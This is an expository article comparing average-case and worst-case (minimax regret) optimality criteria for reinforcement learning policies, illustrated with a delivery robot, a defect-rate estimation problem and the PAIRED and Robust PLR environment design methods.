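# Robust epsilon-Bayes optimality: near-optimal on every environment, or only on average

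## Near-optimal on average and near-optimal on every environment

Robust ε-Bayes optimality is a criterion for judging a policy, the rule an agent uses to choose its actions, when one policy has to work in many different environments. Roughly, a policy meets the criterion if it comes within a small margin ε of the best achievable score on every environment that can occur, including rare ones. Plain ε-Bayes optimality applies the same margin only to the average over environments. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) introduced the robust criterion in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error.

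The distinction matters because developers usually train such agents in a simulator, letting them practise on variants of the environment. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, give the example of a robot that picks objects out of a warehouse bin. The developers may not know in advance how the objects will typically lie, and specifying a realistic distribution over arrangements is slow and error-prone. The common method, domain randomization, draws arrangements from a fixed distribution and trains the robot to do well on average. As Dennis and colleagues point out, this doesn't guarantee that the robot will do well on any particular difficult arrangement.

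### Levels, returns and regret

A level θ is an environment in which every feature that could vary has a definite value. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) uses the word in this sense, following the literature on unsupervised environment design (UED), where an algorithm chooses the levels an agent trains on. The prior P gives the probability of each level, and its support is the set of levels with probability above zero.

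"Prior" can mean two things here. *Robust Bayesian reinforcement learning through tight lower bounds* (2011) uses it for a belief about which environment one is in, and notes that the policy with the best average under that belief may not be the best for the true environment. Jiang and colleagues mean the frequencies with which levels appear in deployment, which they call the ground-truth distribution. The mathematics is the same for both meanings, but a wrong belief is a different kind of mistake from a wrong set of frequencies.

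Suppose a delivery robot is at a junction. It can reach its destination through a short corridor with a fire door, or by a longer route up a ramp. The door is open on 99% of days and shut on 1%, so there are two levels, "open" and "shut", with prior probabilities 0.99 and 0.01. If the door is shut, a robot that has entered the corridor cannot turn back and delivers nothing.

The robot's history, τ, is everything it has observed and done so far in an episode. A policy π maps each history to a probability for each possible action. Policies often need the whole history because, when an agent observes only part of the state, the latest observation may leave out something that an earlier one revealed (Jiang, 2023, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*).

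The return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards. Each reward counts for less the later it comes, by a factor γ per time step. With γ = 0.99, a delivery made 22 steps later is worth about 0.80 as much. The policy's score on a level is its expected return there:

U(π, θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

Let delivery through the corridor be worth 1.00 and delivery by the ramp 0.80. The best return is then 1.00 on "open" and 0.80 on "shut". Regret measures how far a policy falls short of the best for the level it is on:

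Regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of U(π′, θ) − U(π, θ)

Regret is never negative, and it is zero when no policy could have done better on that level. This makes it a fairer measure than raw return when levels differ in difficulty. With the door shut, a return of 0.80 is the best possible, so the regret is zero. If the ramp were blocked as well, the best return would be 0 and every policy would have zero regret, but ranking levels by return alone would mark this level as the most serious problem even though no policy could do better on it.

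### A policy that can see the level

Suppose a lamp at the junction shows whether the door is open. The policy then knows its level before it has to act, which is the easier case for comparing the two criteria. Write U(π) = Σ P(θ) U(π, θ) for the average score under the prior. A policy π is ε-Bayes optimal if

U(π) ≥ U(π′) − ε for every policy π′,

and it is ε-optimal on every level if

Regret(π, θ) ≤ ε for every level θ in the support of P.

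(Jiang and colleagues print a strict inequality in the average criterion. At ε = 0 no policy could satisfy that against itself, so the weak inequality is the workable reading.)

For visible levels, the average criterion amounts to a limit on average regret, though it isn't defined in terms of regret. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove the identity behind this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. A policy that observes the level can copy the best policy for each one, taking the corridor when the lamp is lit and the ramp when it is dark. This single policy is optimal on every level, so the best achievable average return equals the average of the best returns, here 0.99 × 1.00 + 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.998. A policy's average regret is therefore the amount by which its average return falls short of this value.

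Policies A and B are both imperfect. Policy A always takes the corridor when it is open, but when the lamp is dark it takes the ramp only one time in four and otherwise drives into the dead end. Policy B takes the right route on both levels but loses 0.02 each time because it starts slowly.

| | Return, open (99%) | Return, shut (1%) | Average return | Average regret | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
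| Best possible | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.998 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy A | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.992 | 0.006 | 0.60 |
| Policy B | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.978 | 0.020 | 0.02 |

With ε = 0.01, policy A is ε-Bayes optimal and policy B is not, even though A fails three-quarters of the time when the door is shut. With ε = 0.02, both policies are within ε of optimal on average, but only B is within ε of optimal on every level.

Over 10,000 deliveries, A collects about 9,920 units of return and B about 9,780. If the prior is right and the returns already reflect how bad a missed delivery is, an owner who cares about the total should buy A, so A's better average is not necessarily a defect of the criterion. Someone who thinks a failure behind the shut door is worse than the returns reflect disagrees with how the rewards are set.

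A's average regret is 0.60 times the probability of a shut door, while B's is 0.02 whatever that probability is. A therefore has the better average only if the door is shut on fewer than one day in thirty. If the true figure were 10%, A's average regret would be 0.06, three times B's. An owner who took the 1% estimate from a quiet year has reason to prefer B, as does anyone who has to answer to the people behind the door.

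How bad can a policy be on a rare level and still pass on average? The average regret is a sum of terms P(θ) × Regret(π, θ), none of them negative, so no single term can exceed the whole sum. If average regret is at most ε, then for a level of probability p

p × Regret(π, θ) ≤ ε, and so Regret(π, θ) ≤ ε/p.

Policy A reaches this limit exactly. Its average regret is 0.006 and the rare level has probability 0.01, which gives 0.006/0.01 = 0.60. A policy reaches the limit whenever it has zero regret on every level but one and its average regret equals the maximum allowed.

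When returns lie between 0 and 1, regret cannot exceed 1, so the limit has no effect once p is at most ε. An ε-Bayes optimal policy can then fail completely on that environment. A robot that always drives into the corridor, regardless of the lamp, gets 1.00 on "open" and 0 on "shut". Its average regret is 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008, so it is ε-Bayes optimal at ε = 0.01. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the same observation in a theorem about agents that learn the wrong goal.

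In a large space of levels, every level has a probability below ε. The mazes of Dennis and colleagues, for example, have 169 free tiles, on which a generator places the agent, the goal and up to 50 walls. There are more than 10⁴⁰ possible arrangements. If the generator drew uniformly among them, each maze would have a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, and ε/p would be extremely large for all of them.

The derivation also applies to groups of levels. If a group has total probability p, the average regret within it is at most ε/p, so a policy that meets the average criterion still has low average regret on any kind of maze that comes up often. The criterion gives no useful guarantee for a kind of maze that random placement produces with total probability below ε, and these rare kinds may well be the interesting ones. Dennis and colleagues observe that uniformly random placement rarely produces structured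 walls.

The guarantee in the other direction is much simpler. Suppose regret is at most ε on every level, and let Q be any distribution over those levels. Then

Σ Q(θ) Regret(π, θ) ≤ ε Σ Q(θ) = ε.

A policy that is within ε of optimal on every level is also within ε of the best average under every distribution over those levels, including distributions nobody considered in training. The converse holds too, because for each level there is a distribution that puts all its weight on it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state the equivalence in terms of minimax regret, which selects the policy whose largest regret over all levels is smallest. For visible levels that smallest value is zero, and a policy is within ε of the best average under every distribution if and only if its largest regret is at most ε. Both guarantees cover only levels in the set, so neither applies to a flooded junction if the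 designers left it out.

At ε = 0 the two criteria coincide, provided there are finitely many visible levels and each has positive probability. An average of non-negative regrets is zero only if each regret is zero, so a policy that is optimal on average is optimal on every level. (This can fail with a continuum of levels, because a policy can do badly on a set of levels with total probability zero without increasing its average regret.) The difference between A and B therefore comes entirely from approximate optimization, since an algorithm that maximized the average exactly would never produce A.

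However, *Robust Bayesian reinforcement learning through tight lower bounds* describes finding an exactly Bayes-optimal policy as generally intractable, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues model training as returning an arbitrary policy within a threshold of the optimum. Tightening that threshold could provide the stronger guarantee. If the rarest level has probability p, an average regret of at most ε × p guarantees regret of at most ε on every level. For the robot, a margin of 0.02 on the shut door then requires an average regret of 0.0002, a hundred times smaller. The mazes would require an impractically small average regret.

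The average criterion may permit much worse behavior than trained agents actually show. A robot that has learned to read the lamp on "open" days might handle the shut door well after very little practice. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they characterize what is possible and do not model the tendencies of any particular learning algorithm. Finding out whether trained agents fail on rare levels requires experiments.

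### A policy that cannot see the level

Now suppose the lamp is broken, so the junction looks the same on both levels and the robot must choose a route before it can learn anything about the door. A policy can set only the probability q of entering the corridor. Its regret is 0.20 × (1 − q) on "open", where taking the ramp wastes time, and 0.80 × q on "shut", where taking the corridor loses the delivery.

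No policy can now achieve a margin of 0.02 on every level, because "open" would require q to be at least 0.9 and "shut" would require it to be at most 0.025. More training can't change this, because the policy that gets 1.00 on one level and the policy that gets 0.80 on the other take different actions after the same history.

The average criterion does not have this difficulty. Always taking the corridor gives an average return of 0.99, the highest any policy can get without the lamp, so this policy is ε-Bayes optimal with ε = 0. But its regret is 0.80 when the door is shut. The two criteria therefore no longer coincide at ε = 0, and this time approximate optimization is not the cause.

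Regret that no policy can remove, because levels needing different actions look alike, is irreducible regret. For a given distribution over levels it is the smallest average regret that any policy can achieve. Under the robot's prior it is 0.008, the average regret of always taking the corridor. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that average regret then splits into two parts:

average regret = shortfall from the best achievable average + irreducible regret.

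Always taking the ramp, for instance, has an average regret of 0.198. Of this, 0.19 is the shortfall from the best average (0.80 against 0.99), and the remaining 0.008 is irreducible. The irreducible part was zero when the lamp worked, so average regret equaled the shortfall. Hidden levels make average regret larger than the shortfall, and ε-Bayes optimality limits only the shortfall.

Irreducible regret depends on the distribution. If the door were almost always open, or almost always shut, a fixed choice would nearly always be right and little regret would remain. The regret is greatest somewhere between these extremes, and the concepts for finding that point come from game theory.

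In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Here one player picks the policy to minimize regret, and an adversary picks the level to maximize it. A player using a mixed strategy chooses at random with fixed probabilities. For example, the robot enters the corridor with probability q, and the adversary shuts the door with probability s. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing only its own strategy.

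At the robot's equilibrium, the policy enters the corridor one time in five (q = 0.2) and the adversary shuts the door one time in five (s = 0.2). The policy's regret is then 0.16 whether the door is open or shut, so the adversary can't raise it by changing the odds. The corridor and the ramp both have an average regret of 0.16, so changing q wouldn't lower the policy's average regret. Any other q would, however, have a regret above 0.16 on one of the two levels.

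That figure is the minimax regret value, written V*:

V* = min over π of max over θ of Regret(π, θ)

V* is the smallest ε for which some policy is ε-optimal on every level. In a finite game, V* is also the largest irreducible regret that any distribution over levels can produce, because the least regret the policy can guarantee equals the most the adversary can force. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, note that finite games always have a Nash equilibrium. In infinite games, the two values may differ. Because training falls short of exact optima here too, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also define an (ε, δ)-equilibrium, in which the policy is within ε of its best reply to the adversary and the adversary is within δ of its best reply to the policy.

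This game is the theoretical model for regret-based UED. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) still states the training problem this way, with a student policy that minimizes regret and a teacher that selects levels to maximize it.

Beukman and colleagues illustrate irreducible regret with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is at the end of the left arm in one maze and the right arm in the other, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching it and −1 for choosing the wrong arm. An agent that always turns left has a regret of 0 in one maze and 2 in the other. Turning left half the time gives an expected return of 0 and a regret of 1 in both mazes. This is the lowest worst-case regret possible, so V* = 1. No agent can therefore guarantee a regret within ε = 0.02 on every level, while choosing an arm at random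 is enough to guarantee ε = 1.

The robot can minimize its worst-case regret only by accepting a much lower average return. The minimax policy takes the ramp four times in five, although the door is open on 99% of days, and its average return under the true prior is 0.838, against 0.99 for always taking the corridor. When the lamp works, a single policy has both the smallest worst-case regret and the best average return, but without the lamp no policy has both.

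Dennis and colleagues compare six policies on five levels, counting a score of 75 or more as success. One policy scores 75 on every level. Each of the other five scores 100 on four levels and 0 on the remaining one, which differs for each policy. Under a uniform distribution these five average 80, so the average favours a policy that fails on a fifth of the levels. Reweighting the levels does not help, because under any distribution at least one of the five still averages 80 or more. If the policies cannot be mixed, minimax regret selects the one that scores 75 everywhere, because its worst regret is 25, compared with 100 for the others.

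The result changes if a policy may randomize. A policy that picks one of the five uneven policies at random at the start of each episode has an expected return of 80 on every level, so its worst regret is only 20. Minimax regret over mixed strategies therefore ranks this randomized policy above the steady one, even though it scores 0 in one episode out of five on every level. Limiting regret on every level avoids averaging over levels, but the regret on each level is still an average over the policy's random choices.

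Jiang and colleagues' 2022 definition corrects the every-level criterion for hidden levels. It compares policies on the histories that each level produces, and values outcomes using the probabilities that the true prior implies after each history.

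## Estimating a proportion: the same choice in statistical decision theory

Statisticians argued about average and worst-case performance decades before anyone trained agents in simulators, and one of their standard problems lets us compare the two exactly. A factory has a large batch of parts, of which an unknown proportion p are defective. An inspector draws n = 100 parts at random, finds that X are defective, and has to estimate p. The penalty is the squared error, (estimate − p)².

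Here p is the level, the 100 results are the history, and the policy is the estimator, the rule that turns X into an estimate. An estimator's risk at p is its expected penalty there. An inspector who knew p could report it exactly and incur no penalty, so the risk at p is also the regret. Like the robot with the broken lamp, the inspector can't see the level. The same count can come from many values of p, so no estimator has zero regret on all of them.

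### Two estimators

Under a uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the estimator with the lowest average risk is (X + 1)/(n + 2). This is equivalent to adding one imaginary defective part and one imaginary good part to the sample. The estimator with the lowest worst-case risk is (X + √n/2)/(n + √n), which for 100 draws means adding five of each.

Both have the form (X + a)/(n + 2a), with a = 1 and a = 5. The risk is the variance of the estimate plus the square of its bias, and since X has mean np and variance np(1 − p),

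Risk(p) = [ n p(1 − p) + a²(1 − 2p)² ] / (n + 2a)²

For a = 1 this is (1 + 96 p(1 − p))/10,404. It is largest at p = ½, where it equals 25/10,404, or 0.00240. The average of p(1 − p) under the uniform prior is 1/6, so the average risk is 17/10,404, or 0.00163. For a = 5 the terms containing p cancel, so the risk is 25/12,100, or 0.00207, for every p.

| | Risk at p = 0.02 | Risk at p = 0.30 | Risk at p = 0.50 | Average, uniform prior | Worst |
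|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X/100, the plain share | 0.00020 | 0.00210 | 0.00250 | 0.00167 | 0.00250 |
| (X + 1)/102, Bayes | 0.00028 | 0.00203 | 0.00240 | 0.00163 | 0.00240 |
| (X + 5)/110, minimax | 0.00207 | 0.00207 | 0.00207 | 0.00207 | 0.00207 |

The minimax estimator's average risk is 26% above the Bayes estimator's, and the Bayes estimator's worst risk is 16% above the minimax estimator's. The Bayes estimator has lower risk when p is below 0.31 or above 0.69, about 62% of the range.

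For a real factory, the Bayes estimator's advantage is larger than the averages suggest. An inspector who finds two defective parts would report 2.9% with the Bayes estimator and 6.4% with the minimax one. If the true rate is 2%, the minimax estimator has more than seven times the risk. It has lower risk only when roughly a third to two-thirds of the parts in a batch are defective, which is unlikely in a working factory.

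Larger samples favour the Bayes estimator even more. With 10,000 draws, its worst-case risk is only 2% above the minimax value, while the minimax estimator's average risk is 47% above the Bayes estimator's.

### The least favourable prior

Abraham Wald built the general theory of such problems. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), he treats a statistical decision as a zero-sum game and defines a minimax solution as one whose largest risk is as small as possible. He considers a minimax solution generally reasonable when the statistician has no prior or doesn't know it. He also notes a close connection between minimax and Bayes solutions through what he calls a least favourable prior, which makes the lowest achievable average risk as high as possible.

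In the inspector's problem, that prior belongs to the beta family, whose symmetric members have density proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵃ⁻¹. The Bayes estimator under such a prior is (X + a)/(n + 2a). The uniform prior is the case a = 1. The minimax estimator is therefore the Bayes estimator for the prior with a = 5, which puts about 80% of its weight between 0.3 and 0.7.

Wald gives a simple test for finding such pairs. If a Bayes estimator's largest risk equals its average risk under its prior, the estimator is minimax and the prior is least favourable. The estimator is minimax because any rival's largest risk is at least its average risk under the prior, which is at least the Bayes estimator's average risk, and that equals the Bayes estimator's largest risk. The prior is least favourable because the inspector could keep using the same estimator under any other prior, and its average risk would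 never exceed its largest risk. The estimator (X + 5)/110 passes the test because its risk is 0.00207 whatever the true proportion.

The least favourable prior keeps p near ½, where the count is noisiest, but leaves the inspector uncertain of its exact value. If the prior put all its weight on p = ½, the inspector could report ½ without looking and always be right. Even a moderately concentrated prior, with a = 50, brings the lowest achievable average risk down to 0.00124, below the figure for the uniform prior.

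Does every minimax rule have such a prior behind it? This depends on the minimax theorem, under which the order of play makes no difference: as in the robot's game, the most that an adversary can force equals the least that the other player can guarantee. Call the common value V*, the minimax rule δ\* and the least favourable prior ξ\*. Then

average risk of δ\* under ξ\* ≤ largest risk of δ\* = V* = lowest average risk under ξ\* ≤ average risk of δ\* under ξ\*

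The chain begins and ends with the same quantity, so all its terms are equal. The minimax rule therefore attains the lowest average risk under ξ\*, which makes it a Bayes rule for that prior. Wald obtains this result under restrictions he calls weak.

The flat risk is also to be expected. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972) proves for finite games that a minimax rule has a loss of exactly V* in every state to which some least favourable prior gives positive weight. If the loss were lower in such a state, the average loss under that prior would fall below V*.

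An inspector who uses the minimax estimator therefore acts just as if she believed that the defect rate is probably near one half. She may not believe this, but if she finds it ridiculous, she has good reason to doubt the estimate too.

### Why regret and not the penalty itself

Leonard Savage introduced the minimax regret criterion in 1951, according to MDWiki's *Leonard Jimmie Savage*. The *Journal of the American Statistical Association* published his article *The Theory of Statistical Decision* the same year. In the inspector's problem, his criterion agrees with a minimax rule applied to the raw penalty, because the best possible penalty is zero at every p. The two can differ when even someone who knew p would incur a penalty.

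Savage illustrates this in his book with a prediction game that he takes from two other statisticians, Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann. A person watches n tosses of a coin whose probability of heads, p, is unknown, and then names a number c between 0 and 1. The fine is (1 − c)² if the next toss is heads and c² if it is tails. The expected fine is

(c − p)² + p(1 − p)

Someone who wants to minimize the largest expected fine should always name ½, even after a million heads in a row. The expected fine is then ¼ for every p, and any rule that sometimes names another number has an expected fine above ¼ when the coin is fair. Savage calls it absurd to ignore the tosses in this way, and he counts this as an objection to minimizing the largest fine, not to minimizing the largest regret. Regret leaves out p(1 − p), the part of the expected fine that nobody can avoid. What remains is (c − p)², the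 inspector's penalty, and the minimax rule for that penalty uses the tosses.

In the book, Savage examines two versions of the minimax regret rule and holds that neither has a categorical defence. In a preface written in 1971, he lists minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of the statistical schools that define probability as long-run frequency.

### A cap on the worst case

The inspector can choose a compromise between these extremes. In *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, Hodges and Lehmann (1952) propose first deciding how far above the minimax value the largest risk may go, then choosing, among the procedures within that limit, the one with the lowest average risk under a prior guessed from previous experience. They call this a restricted Bayes solution. For returns instead of penalties, it is the policy with the highest average return subject to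 a limit on the worst case.

With no allowance above the minimax risk, the inspector is back at (X + 5)/110. With an allowance of 0.00034 or more, the cap no longer excludes (X + 1)/102. Adding three imaginary parts of each kind lies between them, with an average risk of 0.00175 and a worst risk of 0.00222. That is 7% above the best average and 8% above the best worst case. (The exact restricted Bayes solution for this cap need not have the form (X + a)/(n + 2a), so it may do slightly better.)

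The early steps away from the Bayes estimator add little to the average risk. Going from one imaginary part of each kind to two raises the average risk by 0.00003 and lowers the worst risk by 0.00009. Going from four to five raises the average by 0.00018 and lowers the worst by only 0.00008. An inspector who cares at all about the average would need an unusually strong aversion to the worst case to take that last step.

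The trade-off is less convenient for the robot with the broken lamp because it is linear. Each extra 0.04 of permitted worst-case regret lets the robot enter the corridor 5 percentage points more often and adds 0.0095 to its average return, all the way from the minimax policy to the one that always takes the corridor. There is therefore no obvious place to stop, and the policy depends entirely on the choice of cap.

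The statistician therefore has to supply both a prior and a cap. The cap holds even if the prior is badly wrong, which plain Bayes does not guarantee. A roughly right prior also improves average performance, which plain minimax does not optimize.

### When an unused option changes the choice

Herman Chernoff raised a different kind of objection to minimax regret in 1954. Adding a new option can reverse a person's choice between two old ones, even if the person doesn't take the new option. Suppose a farmer has to plant before knowing whether the year will be dry or wet. The table gives the value of each crop's harvest.

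| | Dry year | Wet year | Largest regret, without millet | Largest regret, with millet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barley | 8 | 12 | 5 | 5 |
| Rice | 4 | 17 | 4 | 8 |
| Millet | 12 | 0 | n/a | 17 |

With only barley and rice on offer, the best harvest is 8 in a dry year and 17 in a wet one. The largest regret is 4 for rice and 5 for barley, so the farmer plants rice. Then the merchant offers millet as well. The best dry-year harvest rises to 12, which raises the regret for planting rice in a dry year from 4 to 8, and the farmer switches to barley even though the barley and rice harvests are the same as before.

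Randomizing doesn't remove the effect. A farmer who can randomize plants barley with probability 4/9 before hearing of millet and 8/9 afterwards, and never plants millet.

The exercises in the University of Washington's *Decisions Under Ignorance* call the relevant principle Chernoff's condition, or Sen's α. It requires that an option chosen from a large set still be a right choice from any smaller set that contains it. The choice of barley violates this condition once millet is withdrawn. Savage's chapter of objections makes the related point that the minimax rule doesn't generate a simple ordering, meaning one fixed ranking of the options. Averaging under a fixed prior does give such a ranking, because the value of rice doesn't depend on what else the merchant sells.

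One reply is that the farmer's situation has changed. If her landlord will compare the harvest with the best crop she could have planted, the option of planting millet raises the standard by which he judges her. This is a fair defence of regret as a measure of accountability, but it doesn't apply to a farmer who only wants enough to eat.

Another reply is that the reversal can happen only if a new option improves on the best previous result in at least one state. No option can do that in the inspector's problem, because reporting the true proportion already gives a penalty of zero. More generally, the objection has little force when the full set of options is fixed in advance. It matters again if someone enlarges the set, for example by fitting the delivery robot with an arm that does well on some levels and badly on others.

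Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, lists eight properties that a rational criterion should have and notes that no commonly used criterion has them all. An iterated form of minimax regret has all eight, but only for decision problems that meet certain conditions, and he gives examples to show that his result requires these conditions.

Rules that avoid probabilities altogether have other problems too. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) reconstructs a theorem of the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who credited his axioms to an earlier discussion paper by Chernoff. The axioms look harmless. For instance, it should not matter which state carries which payoff, or whether a state is split in two when each option has the same payoff in both halves. Together they force a person to be indifferent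 between any two options with the same best and worst payoffs. Payoffs of 0, 0 and 1 in three states then count as no worse than 0, 1 and 1, although the second option is better in one state and equal in the others. So a violation of one attractive condition is weak evidence against minimax regret in particular, and better evidence that a person with a usable prior should not discard that prior.

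### Minimax-Bayes reinforcement learning

The inspector sees one sample and makes one report, whereas a reinforcement learning agent acts many times, and each action affects what it observes next. A good policy therefore has to learn about the environment while acting in it. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) extends the least favourable prior to this setting, following *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret* (Androulakis and Dimitrakakis, 2014).

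Their environments are Markov decision processes (MDPs), in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Nature, the adversary in this game, picks a prior over MDPs without seeing the agent's policy. The agent picks an adaptive policy, whose actions can depend on the whole history. Buening and colleagues score the game by regret because nature could otherwise win trivially by choosing environments in which every reward is zero.

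Bayesian regret is the average regret under the prior, while Bayes-optimal regret is the shortfall that ε-Bayes optimality limits. The difference between them is the irreducible regret. *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (2024) calls this difference the minimum Bayesian regret, and its largest value over all priors the worst-case minimum Bayesian regret.

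For Bayesian regret, the minimax theorem holds if there are finitely many MDPs with finitely many states and actions, a known reward function and a fixed finite horizon. There are then finitely many deterministic policies, even counting those that use the whole history, and any randomized policy is equivalent to a lottery over them. The average regret is linear in both the lottery and the prior, so the standard theorem applies.

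For Bayes-optimal regret, the theorem fails when two of the MDPs have no optimal policy in common. In the broken lamp example, if the adversary first announces the odds of a shut door, the robot can reply with the best policy for those odds, and its shortfall is zero. If the robot commits to a policy first, the adversary can choose the door's state in response and make the shortfall at least 0.16. The shortfall depends on who moves first, so the game has no value.

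Buening and colleagues also prove that, for finitely many MDPs, the worst-case minimum Bayesian regret equals the minimax regret, but they stress that a policy that is Bayes-optimal under the worst prior need not be minimax. In the robot example, always taking the corridor and always taking the ramp are both optimal under the worst prior, but their worst regrets are 0.80 and 0.20, compared with 0.16 for the minimax mixture. The inspector doesn't have this problem because under squared error each count has a single best estimate. A developer who found the worst prior and trained one deterministic policy to be optimal under it could still get a fragile policy.

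The worst prior depends heavily on the task. Buening and colleagues looked for it in a two-armed bandit, a choice between two slot machines with unknown chances of paying out, where the agent can compute a Bayes-optimal policy exactly. With a discount factor of 0.9, they found a beta prior with both parameters near 0.8 for each arm. This prior puts more weight near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior, whereas the inspector's worst prior is concentrated in the middle. In both problems, the worst prior becomes more concentrated as the agent has more to gain from learning, through larger samples for the inspector and a higher discount factor in the bandit.

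In experiments with sets of 16 MDPs, the minimax policy had a clearly lower worst-case regret than the policy optimized for a uniform prior. Buening and colleagues leave open whether the game has a value for infinite families of MDPs, with priors such as products of Dirichlet distributions. They still trained policies in that setting, on MDPs with five states and two actions over 1,000 steps, and compared three of them under six priors. The approximate minimax policy was the most robust overall, but without knowing that the game has a value, they could not guarantee the same result under other priors.

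## Mazes built by an adversary: how equilibrium bounds regret

A computer can search directly for the worst prior over 16 small environments. Dennis and colleagues' mazes are far too numerous for a direct search, so training has to find the policy and the adversary's distribution together, by trial and error. The theory describes the guarantee that would hold if the two reached an equilibrium.

In unsupervised environment design, the developer leaves some features of the environment unspecified, and an algorithm repeatedly chooses them as the agent learns. Here, those features are the positions of the agent, the goal and the walls.

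The agent moves through a 13 × 13 grid with a wall around it. It sees only a 5 × 5 patch of the maze and the direction it faces, so it needs a network with memory. An agent that reaches the goal at step M of an episode with a limit of T steps receives

1 − 0.9 × M/T,

and an agent that runs out of time receives 0. With T = 250, reaching the goal in 25 steps pays 0.91 and reaching it in 225 steps pays 0.19. (The examples below leave out the discount factor.)

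### Three ways of choosing the mazes

An environment design method takes the agent's current policy and returns a distribution over levels. Dennis and colleagues match three of these methods to classical decision rules. Domain randomization corresponds to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats all possibilities as equally likely. An adversary that minimizes the agent's return corresponds to Wald's minimax rule, and one that maximizes the agent's regret corresponds to Savage's minimax regret rule.

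Domain randomization rarely produces structured walls because scattered blocks seldom line up. If 50 blocks land at random on different tiles, the chance that at least one row or column becomes a wall with a single gap is about 1 in 24,000. The chance of two such walls running parallel is about 1 in 40 billion. Shorter walls are more common, but most random layouts are clutter that the agent can walk around.

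An adversary that minimizes return has the opposite fault. The lowest possible return is 0, and the easiest way to force it is to wall off the goal, which takes only two blocks if the goal is in a corner. Every policy then gets 0, so the agent has nothing to learn from. Dennis and colleagues saw the same thing in a simulated hopping robot, where the adversary applied extra forces to the joints. Once the adversary reached full strength, it drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training.

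Maximizing the worst-case return can be a poor rule even when the optimization is perfect. Dennis and colleagues give an example with two levels and two policies. The first policy scores 0 on both levels, and the second scores 100 on one level and −1 on the other. The rule selects the first policy because its worst score is one point higher.

Regret is zero in a maze that no policy can solve, so an adversary that seeks regret gains nothing by walling off the goal. It has to build a maze that some policy could solve but the current one doesn't. In practice, regret can't be measured exactly because the best possible return in each maze is unknown.

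### PAIRED: measuring regret against a second agent

Dennis and colleagues' algorithm, Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED), uses a second agent as a stand-in for the best possible policy. The protagonist is the agent that the developer wants to train, and the antagonist is its rival. A third network, the generator, builds the mazes. Each round of training has four steps:

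1. The generator places the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 blocks one at a time. A block on an occupied tile has no effect, so the generator can build a sparser maze.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play several episodes in the maze.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The generator and the antagonist receive this estimate as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative. A standard reinforcement learning update then adjusts all three.

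Suppose the antagonist's best run takes 50 steps, for a return of 0.82. The protagonist plays four episodes, reaching the goal after 100 steps in two of them (0.64 each) and running out of time in the other two (0 each). Its average return is 0.32, so the estimated regret is 0.50. The estimate would be 0 if the goal were walled off, because both agents would get 0, or if both agents solved the maze equally fast every time.

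The bonus for speed also affects how hard the mazes are. If the protagonist fails in two mazes, and the antagonist solves one in 25 steps and the other in 150, the generator's reward is 0.91 for the short maze and 0.46 for the long one. Its reward is highest for the easiest maze that the protagonist can't yet solve. As the protagonist masters short mazes, the generator stops getting rewards for them and has to build longer ones. Dennis and colleagues observed this progression in their training runs.

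The two agents can also train on the ordinary maze reward while the generator still maximizes regret. Dennis and colleagues found that this worked better for learning to solve complex mazes. They suspect the regret signal was too noisy, since it depends on how the other agent happens to perform. Their transfer results, however, come from agents trained on regret.

A Nash equilibrium among PAIRED's three players, in which none can gain by changing only its own behavior, doesn't guarantee that the protagonist has a minimax regret policy. If both agents stand still in every maze and the generator always builds impossible ones, the players are in a Nash equilibrium, even though the protagonist would also fail in solvable mazes. Neither agent can improve because the goal is out of reach, and the generator can't gain because two agents that never move get the same return in any maze.

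Dennis and colleagues' theorem rules this case out by requiring the antagonist and the generator to jointly play a best reply to the protagonist. If they could change strategies together, the generator would build a solvable maze and the antagonist would solve it. Without this condition, the theory guarantees only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every maze, which means little if the antagonist is weak. Dennis and colleagues also tried two variants that break this coordination by giving the antagonist's role to whichever agent is currently doing best. Both transferred less well than the original.

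### Searching for mazes instead of learning to build them

Training a generator is hard because it makes some fifty decisions before it gets feedback on the finished maze. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) uses no trained generator. It adapts Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), which samples random levels and replays the useful ones, into an algorithm called Robust PLR.

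In each episode, Robust PLR chooses at random between exploring and replaying. When it explores, it runs the agent in a new random maze only to estimate regret, without updating the policy. If the estimate is high enough, it adds the maze to a buffer of limited size. When it replays, it picks a maze from the buffer, favouring those with high estimated regret and those it hasn't used recently, then runs the agent in it and updates the policy.

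Regret can be estimated without an antagonist. One estimate takes the highest return the agent has ever achieved in the maze and subtracts the future return its value network predicts. Another averages the amounts by which the agent did better than the network predicted during the episode.

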